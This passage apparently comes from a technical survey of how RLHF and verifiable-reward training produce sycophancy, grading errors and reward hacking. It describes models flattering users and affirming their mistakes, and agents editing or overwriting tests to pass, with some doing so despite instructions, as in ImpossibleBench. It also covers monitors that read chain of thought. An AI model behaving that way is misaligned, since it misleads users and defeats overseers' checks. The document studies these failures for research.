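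OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Over the weekend it monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach a very large number of people.

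OpenAI's first explanation, a short statement from the following days titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account blames several changes in combination. It adds that the clicks probably amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it reports no experiment that removed one change at a time. The incident is therefore weak evidence that a reward based on clicks causes sycophancy by itself, but better evidence that a release process can miss sycophancy when its main information from users is whether they liked the model.

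### How optimisation amplifies agreement

A cleaner argument comes from theory. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. The starting model agrees with the belief in some of its answers and corrects it in others. They assume the ideal form of reinforcement learning from the last section, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales. They write this as exp(βr), so their β is 1/λ and measures optimisation pressure. (It has nothing to do with the β in the overoptimisation curves.)

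Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

Cov(A, exp(βr)) / average of exp(βr)

where the covariance and the average both refer to the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high reward in the answers that the model was already writing.

Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief, and that agreeing answers get 1 point more than correcting ones. At β = 1, training multiplies the relative weight of the agreeing answers by e (about 2.72). Their share becomes 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), which is 54%. At β = 2, it is 76%. If correcting answers get the extra point instead, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

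| β | Start at 30%, agreement earns 1 more | Start at 30%, correction earns 1 more | Start at 1%, agreement earns 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 21% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% | 7% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.3% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues say that a model that is confident in its own knowledge, and so almost never agrees with the false belief, is effectively safe from amplification. This is true under mild pressure, but the last column shows that at β = 5, a model that initially agreed in 1% of its answers agrees in most of them.

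Under weak pressure, only the average rewards matter. The change in the agreeing share is then about β times the covariance between agreement and the reward itself. For the 30% model, this is 0.21β for each point of difference between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. Under strong pressure, a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. Suppose that agreeing answers always earn 1, while correcting answers earn 0 except for one in a hundred that earns 5. The agreeing share rises from 30% to 39% at β = 0.5, but is only 32% at β = 1 and about 1% at β = 2. If the rare high scores belong to flattering answers instead, the share can fall at first and then rise, so a team that sees sycophancy fall under weak pressure cannot assume that it will keep falling under stronger pressure.

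Best-of-n works similarly, but it weights each answer by its percentile raised to the power n − 1 instead of by exp(βr). Any behaviour over-represented among the highest-scoring answers therefore becomes more common as n increases.

### Rater bias

The reward model learns to score agreement highly from people's comparisons of answers. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, can create a reward gap between agreement and correction, because comparing two agreeing answers doesn't show which kind is better. Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each mixed pair, then average them. If the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, that average equals the reward gap.

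A gap of 1 point means that raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. A milder preference of 60% gives a gap of 0.41. In the 30% example, that smaller gap raises the share of agreeing answers to only 39% at β = 1, but to 76% at β = 5. A model trained hard on raters' choices can therefore become badly biased even if the raters are only mildly biased.

However, the share of comparisons that agreement wins can mislead about which answers the reward favours, because the reward depends on the average log-odds of winning. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. When the formula fits the raters' choices poorly, even the average log-odds can give the wrong direction for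 the bias, unless the bias is large compared with the error in the fit.

This bias favors the user's view, whatever it is. Raters who reward agreement would reward a model for telling a policy's supporters that it works and its opponents that it fails. Balancing the training data between supporters and opponents would leave the bias in place.

Raters who prefer agreement to truth may find an agreeing answer kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's misconception, so the false answer looks correct to them. If this second cause is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not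 tested it. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks are close to the worst case for this bias, because the person who clicks is normally the person who asked.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' working conditions are another source of bias. Suppose that raters who have spent weeks on distressing material choose the more soothing of two answers 55% of the time, when in a calmer state they would have split evenly. Collecting a million labels from them would measure the 55% very precisely but would not remove the error. Checking whether raters agree would not help much either, since people under the same strain may drift in the same direction. This bias would favour a validating tone whether or not the answer endorsed a false belief. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and most of the public evidence of strain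 comes from people who label harmful content, which is a different job from ranking answers.

### A test with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by taking questions from factual tests such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and adding pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. In others the user disputes the model's first answer and asks whether the model is sure. For each prompt the team generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does. An agreeing answer describes how the body converts muscle into fat, while a correcting answer explains that it can't.

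Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This share was slightly higher when the user disputed the first answer. It was similar across the three models, so using a larger one did not help within this range.

A scorer unaffected by truth or agreement would rate the accurate answer higher about half the time, so these reward models do reward accuracy to some extent. But on about a third of the prompts, training would push the model towards the user's mistake. The exact figure is uncertain because the two sets of answers came from different instructions and may differ in style as well as content. For example, agreeing answers may sound warmer or more confident, and the team did not control for length. At least one prompt also contains no mistake to correct, because it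 asks for the model's favourite colour.

The team then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher average reward, and applied best-of-n to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only been fine-tuned. As n grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

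This result is partly built in, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. It still adds something to the theory, because the team had measured the gap on a different model's answers, and a difference in averages might not hold among the highest-scoring answers. A version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version across the full set of prompts. This training is closer to what developers do, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

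### Penalising agreement

If the reward pays for agreement with false beliefs, a developer can subtract the payment. Shapira and colleagues derive how much to subtract from each answer that endorses a false belief:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average exp(βr) of agreeing answers / average exp(βr) of correcting answers)

When this comes out negative, the reward already favours correction and the penalty is zero. In the example with a 1-point gap, the penalty is 1 point at every β, and the share of agreeing answers is 30% after training, as it was before. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary training would have produced. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of any two correcting answers or any two agreeing answers, so the model keeps whatever else it learned from the reward.

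The correction stops sycophancy from growing but does not remove the sycophancy that was already there. In the example, a penalty of 3 points at β = 1 would reduce agreement to about 5%, but the outcome would be further from the ordinary result. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt also takes too much computation at scale. A single penalty for all prompts can keep the average level of sycophancy from rising, but it will be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

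Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. No one has yet tested whether a carefully sized penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a crude one.

The harder problem is the detector that decides when the penalty applies. It could be another language model acting as judge, a small classifier, or a simple readout of the model's internal activations. Any detector will make mistakes, because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse a belief through what it emphasises. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against the detector risks exploiting these mistakes. The detector is a proxy, like the reward model it corrects, and has the same weaknesses under optimisation. A model might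 learn, for instance, to open with "that's one way to see it" and then support the user's mistaken belief in the rest of the answer.

It also requires knowing that the user's belief is false. A developer can look up the answer to a question about muscle and fat, but usually can't look up whether someone was right to walk out of a family dinner.

### What affirmation does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine questions of this second kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They study what they call social sycophancy, where a model affirms the person and not necessarily any claim. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply flatters the user while contradicting their statement. A detector that looked only for agreement with the stated belief would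 miss this.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on 11,587 prompts from three sources. The first was ordinary requests for advice, where people endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of cases and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster had behaved badly, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third was descriptions of harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, which the models endorsed 47% of the time.

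Cheng and colleagues summarise this by writing that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The figure is evidently a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of the three gaps (48, 51 and 47). On the advice questions, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did.

For the advice questions and the harmful conduct, these rates count only answers that explicitly took a side. The typical model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 descriptions of harmful conduct. Models therefore explicitly endorsed harmful conduct, such as forging signatures, in roughly a tenth of all answers to those prompts, which is still a lot but much less than half.

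Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then measured the effect of affirmation. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of chat. Participants gave ratings on seven-point scales.

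| Effect of affirming replies compared with disapproving ones | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the conflict | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, the live chat raised participants' belief that they were right by 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by 10%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the letters written after disapproving replies contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after affirming replies. Using a warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to these judgements, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from a person or from an AI. One possible reason for the effect is that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's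 point of view.

Participants nevertheless preferred the affirming replies. They rated these replies about 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the source more. In both the first experiment and the live chat, they were also about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers often took "neutral" replies as mild approval. So they cannot show how much of the difference comes from affirmation making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them contrite. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The first two experiments avoid this problem by using dilemmas in which the community had already judged the user to be in the wrong. But those participants were only imagining the situation. All three experiments measured intentions just after the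 exchange and did not follow up on what people did.

### Why satisfaction data miss the harm

If a company had run the live-chat experiment as an A/B test with the usual measures, the affirming model would have won. Users rated it higher for quality and trust, and more of them intended to use it again. None of those measures captures the effect on a friend or partner who didn't get an apology.

Users cannot easily report the harm themselves, because someone who leaves the conversation surer of being right has no reason to think the advice was poor. Participants often described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, those who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected. The error in the ratings is therefore tied to the harm, so collecting more ratings measures approval more precisely without correcting the error.

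After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help when users come to regret advice, for example after quitting a job on a chatbot's encouragement and failing to find another. It will help less when the advice harms other people, or when the user never discovers the mistake. Counting how many users return has the same weakness, since affirmation made people more inclined to return.

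Cheng and colleagues could see the harm because they measured something other than approval. They asked participants what they intended to do about the conflict, and compared the answers of people who had received different kinds of reply. An ordinary A/B test already has two groups, so a company could add similar questions for a sample of consenting users. The answers would still be self-reports, but they would be about the dispute rather than the chatbot.

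### Where user feedback finds real faults

The clicks are still often useful, according to OpenAI, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This is easy to believe when users can check the result themselves. If a formula gives an error in the user's spreadsheet, or the model ignored half of the request, the user knows this better than any rater, so a complaint is good evidence of a fault.

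User feedback also helped to expose the GPT-4o problem. Users had helped to produce favourable scores in a small A/B test, but their feedback was among the signals OpenAI was reading over the weekend when it decided that the update had failed. The feedback may have revealed the problem partly because far more people were now using the model, and probably also because staff were interpreting it, whereas the A/B test had reduced it to an average.

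Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses feedback in this second way. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, the company receives the conversation. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the researchers searched these conversations for cases where earlier models had been sycophantic and used them to test new models. The click only brings a conversation to the company's attention, and a separate grader decides whether the answer was sycophantic. A flattering answer can therefore be marked as sycophantic even if the user gave it a thumbs-up.

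### Sycophancy in more recent models

Developers now measure sycophancy directly and train against it. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040.

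If the method that supplied the training reward also produced these scores, some of the improvement could come from the model exploiting that method's errors. The early A/B tests are more informative because they sampled answers from real traffic. Sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. That suggests the improvement extended beyond the prepared messages, though OpenAI called the measurement preliminary, and both figures still depend on its own definition of sycophancy.

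Anthropic's figures come from a sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. About 38,000 of them were requests for personal guidance, and an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Sycophancy rose from 9% to 18% when users pushed back, which they did most often in conversations about relationships.

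Anthropic then built artificial conversations about relationships from the patterns that had led to sycophancy. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic tested the new models by giving them the first part of a real conversation in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic, with the earlier Claude's replies presented as their own. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, which makes it harder for them to change course. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other areas of advice.

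The researchers caution that much else changed between the two versions, so they can't attribute the drop to the new training data. A Claude model did the grading, and people checked only a small part of its work. A test made from conversations where earlier models failed may also overstate how well a newer model performs if it fails in different places.

Anthropic's 9% and the 47% and 51% from the *Science* study measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that sycophancy has nearly disappeared. Anthropic's figure is the share of all requests for guidance in which its grader found too little frankness or too much praise. Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements of conduct that was harmful or that a community had condemned, and for the harmful conduct they left out answers that took no side. A comparison over time would need the same prompts and the same grader for old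 and new models, preferably a grader that none of the models had trained against.

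## Right-or-wrong grading by answer checkers and software tests

If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can mark a model's response as right or wrong. A reward computed this way is called a *verifiable reward*, and flattery doesn't raise it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is now the basis of most openly available reasoning models. RLVR avoids the human raters' errors that caused much of the trouble with approval, but the programs that replace the raters also make errors.

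### How the training works

The Chinese company DeepSeek made RLVR popular with the model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a version named R1-Zero from a pretrained model using only reinforcement learning, without the usual fine-tuning on human examples.

At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A program took the final answer from each response and compared it with the correct one. For programming problems, it instead ran the code on a fixed set of tests. In this kind of training, a correct response usually earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. R1-Zero could also earn a further reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

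The algorithm then compared each response with the other responses to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, ignoring the format reward. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If only one response is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

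R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses also became much longer, and the model began to check and revise its own work, though it was not directly rewarded for doing so.

DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models hack them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. A reward model is reliable only near the answers that people compared, whereas the correct answer to a sum stays correct however much training changes the model. DeepSeek's settings reflect its confidence in right-or-wrong grading. It set the weight on the KL penalty to only 0.001 and replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest version every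 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep R1-Zero close to its original starting point.

DeepSeek's checker did not score readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek also wanted R1 to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation, where no answer key exists, so it had to use reward models there. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

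### What a proof checker establishes

Graders differ in how much doubt remains after an answer passes, and a formal proof checker leaves the least. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, its kernel, can check that every step follows from earlier ones and reject an argument with a gap, however fluently it is explained.

Some recent mathematical claims rest partly on such checks. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Quartz (2026) reported in August that the model behind them was Astra, then unreleased, and that OpenAI had published Lean proofs along with a 249-page manuscript. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but the published files contain no such placeholders.

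Checking an argument is slow without a formal proof. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) cautions that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review.

Even a perfect proof checker certifies only the formal statement, and somebody has to make that statement match the intended problem. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. A theorem about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true whatever it claims, because no such numbers exist. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven, across five benchmarks of formal problems. Some statements were empty and therefore too easy to prove, and others were impossible to prove.

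This weakness is manageable for ten famous problems, since experts can read ten formal statements much faster than they can check 249 pages of argument. It matters more in training, where a program may translate many problems into Lean and nobody reads the translations. Gupta and Joshi describe one system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

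### Matching answers and running tests

Comparing only final answers misses errors that a proof checker would catch, because it doesn't check the reasoning. A model that makes two mistakes that cancel out still gets full marks.

When answer checkers go wrong, they mostly reject correct answers. A simple program can reject "0.5" because the expected answer is written as "1/2". In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers recognised only 86–93% of correct maths answers and 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. One group of researchers re-examined 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of the checker's mistakes came from language, formatting or notation.

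A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, which is consistent with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand. If two training runs are marked by different configurations, a difference in their scores may come from the configurations rather than the training.

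Software tests leave the most unchecked, because a program may have to handle endlessly many inputs and a test suite tries only a few of them. Tests therefore err mainly by accepting wrong work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks used for training, which found that 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Code can also pass every sensible test and still be unusable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a small trial, described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), in which an AI agent worked on real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

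Adding tests does not always help. When language models wrote extra tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of the new tests were defective because they rejected a solution known to be correct.

### Scoring only right answers rewards guessing

A grader can mark every answer correctly and still teach a model something its developers do not want. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of an obscure poet, and the model is 20% confident in its best guess. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the guess has an expected score of

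0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead costs a point, the guess is worth

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and "I don't know" is the better response. In general, with a penalty of c for errors, guessing pays only when the model's confidence exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. With no penalty it is zero, so the model should always guess.

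*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if a grader gives only 1 or 0 and never gives credit for abstaining, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The paper argues that such grading helps to keep confident falsehoods in language models after training, and finds that the vast majority of popular evaluations grade this way. Unlike the log loss used in pretraining, accuracy does not reward a model for reporting how confident it is.

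Developers can keep the same grader but change how many points each kind of answer earns. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, the model Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. By these figures, wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of all questions to about 27%, while correct answers fell only to 18%.

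However, that reward always gives "I don't know" full marks, so a perfect optimiser would never answer anything. The good result depends on training having stopped well short of that point. A safer rule gives partial credit for abstaining. With a credit of 0.3, for example, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 30% confident. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this credit on maths problems and other datasets, and found that moderate values could cut wrong answers significantly without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

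The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much harm the error would do, which ranges from none in a pub quiz to a possible death from a wrong drug dose. Answer keys don't contain this information, so the developers have to supply it.

### One attempt against many

The accuracy that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero is an average over single attempts, which researchers call *pass@1*. They write *pass@k* for the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

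1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Take a test with two problems, A and B.

| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good on a single attempt, yet it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

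*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) looked for this pattern by comparing base models with their RLVR-trained versions across several model families, sizes, training algorithms and benchmarks. Its main finding is that the base models already contained all of the trained models' lines of reasoning. The trained models could no longer solve some problems that their base models could.

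The advantage formula may explain this. When all 16 responses to a problem fail, the problem gives no training signal, so training can strengthen only solutions that the model already finds occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training has this limit and fails on exactly the problems where a model most needs new reasoning, but argues that a curriculum, a planned order of problems, can extend the limit.

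Large values of k also raise the score of a model that guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so among hundreds of attempts some will be right by luck, and a checker that compares only final answers will count them. Base models give more varied answers and probably gain more from this, so some of the problems they appear able to solve may not reflect reasoning. Counting only solutions with sound steps would resolve this, but a person or program would then have to judge the steps.

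The best metric depends on how people will use the model. Someone who asks a question once wants a high pass@1, but a mathematician who can check a thousand attempts with Lean needs only one to succeed, so a narrower model is worse for them even if it is more reliable.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that models from the Qwen2.5-Math family improved substantially on standard maths tests after training with rewards that were random, based only on the answer's format, or given for incorrect answers. A random reward is equally likely for right and wrong answers, so it can't teach a model which answers are right. An improved score after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is therefore weaker evidence that the reward works than it seems.

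Researchers have proposed several explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to *clipping*, a limit on how much one update can change the model. With random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how concentrated the model's outputs are. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy on that problem rises to 100%, even though the rewards carry no information about which answer is correct. Accuracy falls to zero on a problem where the most common answer is wrong, and the paper warns that concentrated outputs can be poor.

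The same paper notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt wording, and that one study left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Such a change can shift the starting score considerably, so some of the reported gain might come from the model returning to a format that the checker can read.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes instead that useless rewards lead the Qwen models to recall answers stored during pretraining. If so, part of the gain on those tests would not carry over to new problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. Early in pretraining, its models barely improved with either correct or random rewards, and later versions improved only with correct rewards. During mid-training, a stage that follows pretraining, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. Random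 rewards supplied no knowledge, so the ability must have been there beforehand or come from the training process itself.

These explanations can all be partly true, and they may apply to different models. Whichever explanations hold, a training run with random rewards is a useful control, and developers can credit the grader only with improvement beyond that control.

### Errors that a model can learn to use

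A verifier that makes mistakes need not ruin training. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share a of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects a share b of correct ones, at random. A correct response then earns 1 − b on average and an incorrect one earns a, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − a − b

With no grading errors, J is 1. If a is 10% and b is 20%, J is 0.7, and the model should still learn, but more slowly. When J is 0, the reward is unrelated to whether the answer is right, and when J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

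Experiments broadly support this. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a gap of just 0.2. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. But the formula doesn't explain every result, because another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

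Real test suites err systematically. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that a weak suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time. A model that happens to write such a program can learn to write it again. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) added several kinds of error to the grading of arithmetic tasks. Consistently rejecting certain correct answers did about as much harm as random errors, but consistently accepting certain wrong answers could stop the model from improving or make its accuracy collapse. The overall error rate did not predict which of the two would happen.

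Gupta and Joshi report that when the grader was set to accept any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. The model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time, because doing so gave too little advantage over solving the problem. Model-based graders can fail in the same way without anyone planting the fault. In one run where a language model acted as judge, 94% of the outputs became a stock opening phrase, "Thought Process:".

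The damage is often smaller. In another study, training on leaky software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The model got no worse, but almost none of the increase in reward reflected progress.

A wrong response that passes the check receives a reward of 1, just as a correct one does. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during RLVR is in general not enough to detect these accepted errors, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct responses. They propose auditing some responses with a more trustworthy method and feeding the results back into training. If this correction affects training more strongly than the faulty reward does, accepted errors become rarer and correct responses more common. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing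 only some of the responses was enough to achieve both.

### Cheating on software tests

*Reward hacking* is earning a high score without doing the intended task. An *agent*, a model that can run commands and edit files, may be able to do this by tampering with the tests themselves as well as by exploiting weak ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a training study in which the model could overwrite its own evaluator. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts, and its true accuracy was 1.2%. In a similar study, however, the model learned to cheat in only two of eight runs that used reinforcement learning alone.

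METR catalogued reward hacking in its own evaluations during 2025 by having automated monitors read the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers. METR concluded that in these cases the models knew the cheating went against users' intentions and did it anyway, rather than misunderstanding the task. METR also tested the limits of this monitoring by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that it had used the clue.

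It is hard to measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, because cheats and honest solutions both pass the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took two sets of coding problems, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained exercises) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software with many files), and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test might require 3 where the instructions imply 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that requires a different result. They told the agents to follow the instructions where the two disagreed, so any pass is a cheat and the ideal score is 0%.

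For SWE-bench, they checked that both the known correct fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests, and discarded tasks where either passed. They made no such check for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents changed the tests despite being explicitly told not to, while others wrote code that passed the tests without following the instructions.

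The table shows the effect of two remedies on the conflicting tasks. One is a strict prompt that tells the agent to stop and explain if a test looks wrong. The other lets the agent hand the task back to a person, which ends the run.

| Remedy | Tasks | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
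| Strict prompt | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand back | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand back | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short exercises but had only a modest effect on larger ones. On the larger exercises, the option to hand the task back reduced cheating by the OpenAI models much more than the strict prompt did, though it had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 therefore seems to come from a set-up in which passing is the only way to finish.

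When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell to near zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, honest tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored honest performance but stopped only the cheats that depended on editing the tests. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Automated monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where agents cheated most.

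### Does cheating in training spread?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might learn only that, or it might develop a broader habit of acting against what people want. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

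In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of whether ordinary reward hacking can have the same effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later post on the same question, describes how they fine-tuned models on synthetic documents and trained them in coding environments taken from Anthropic's production training. The resulting misalignment was strong and consistent.

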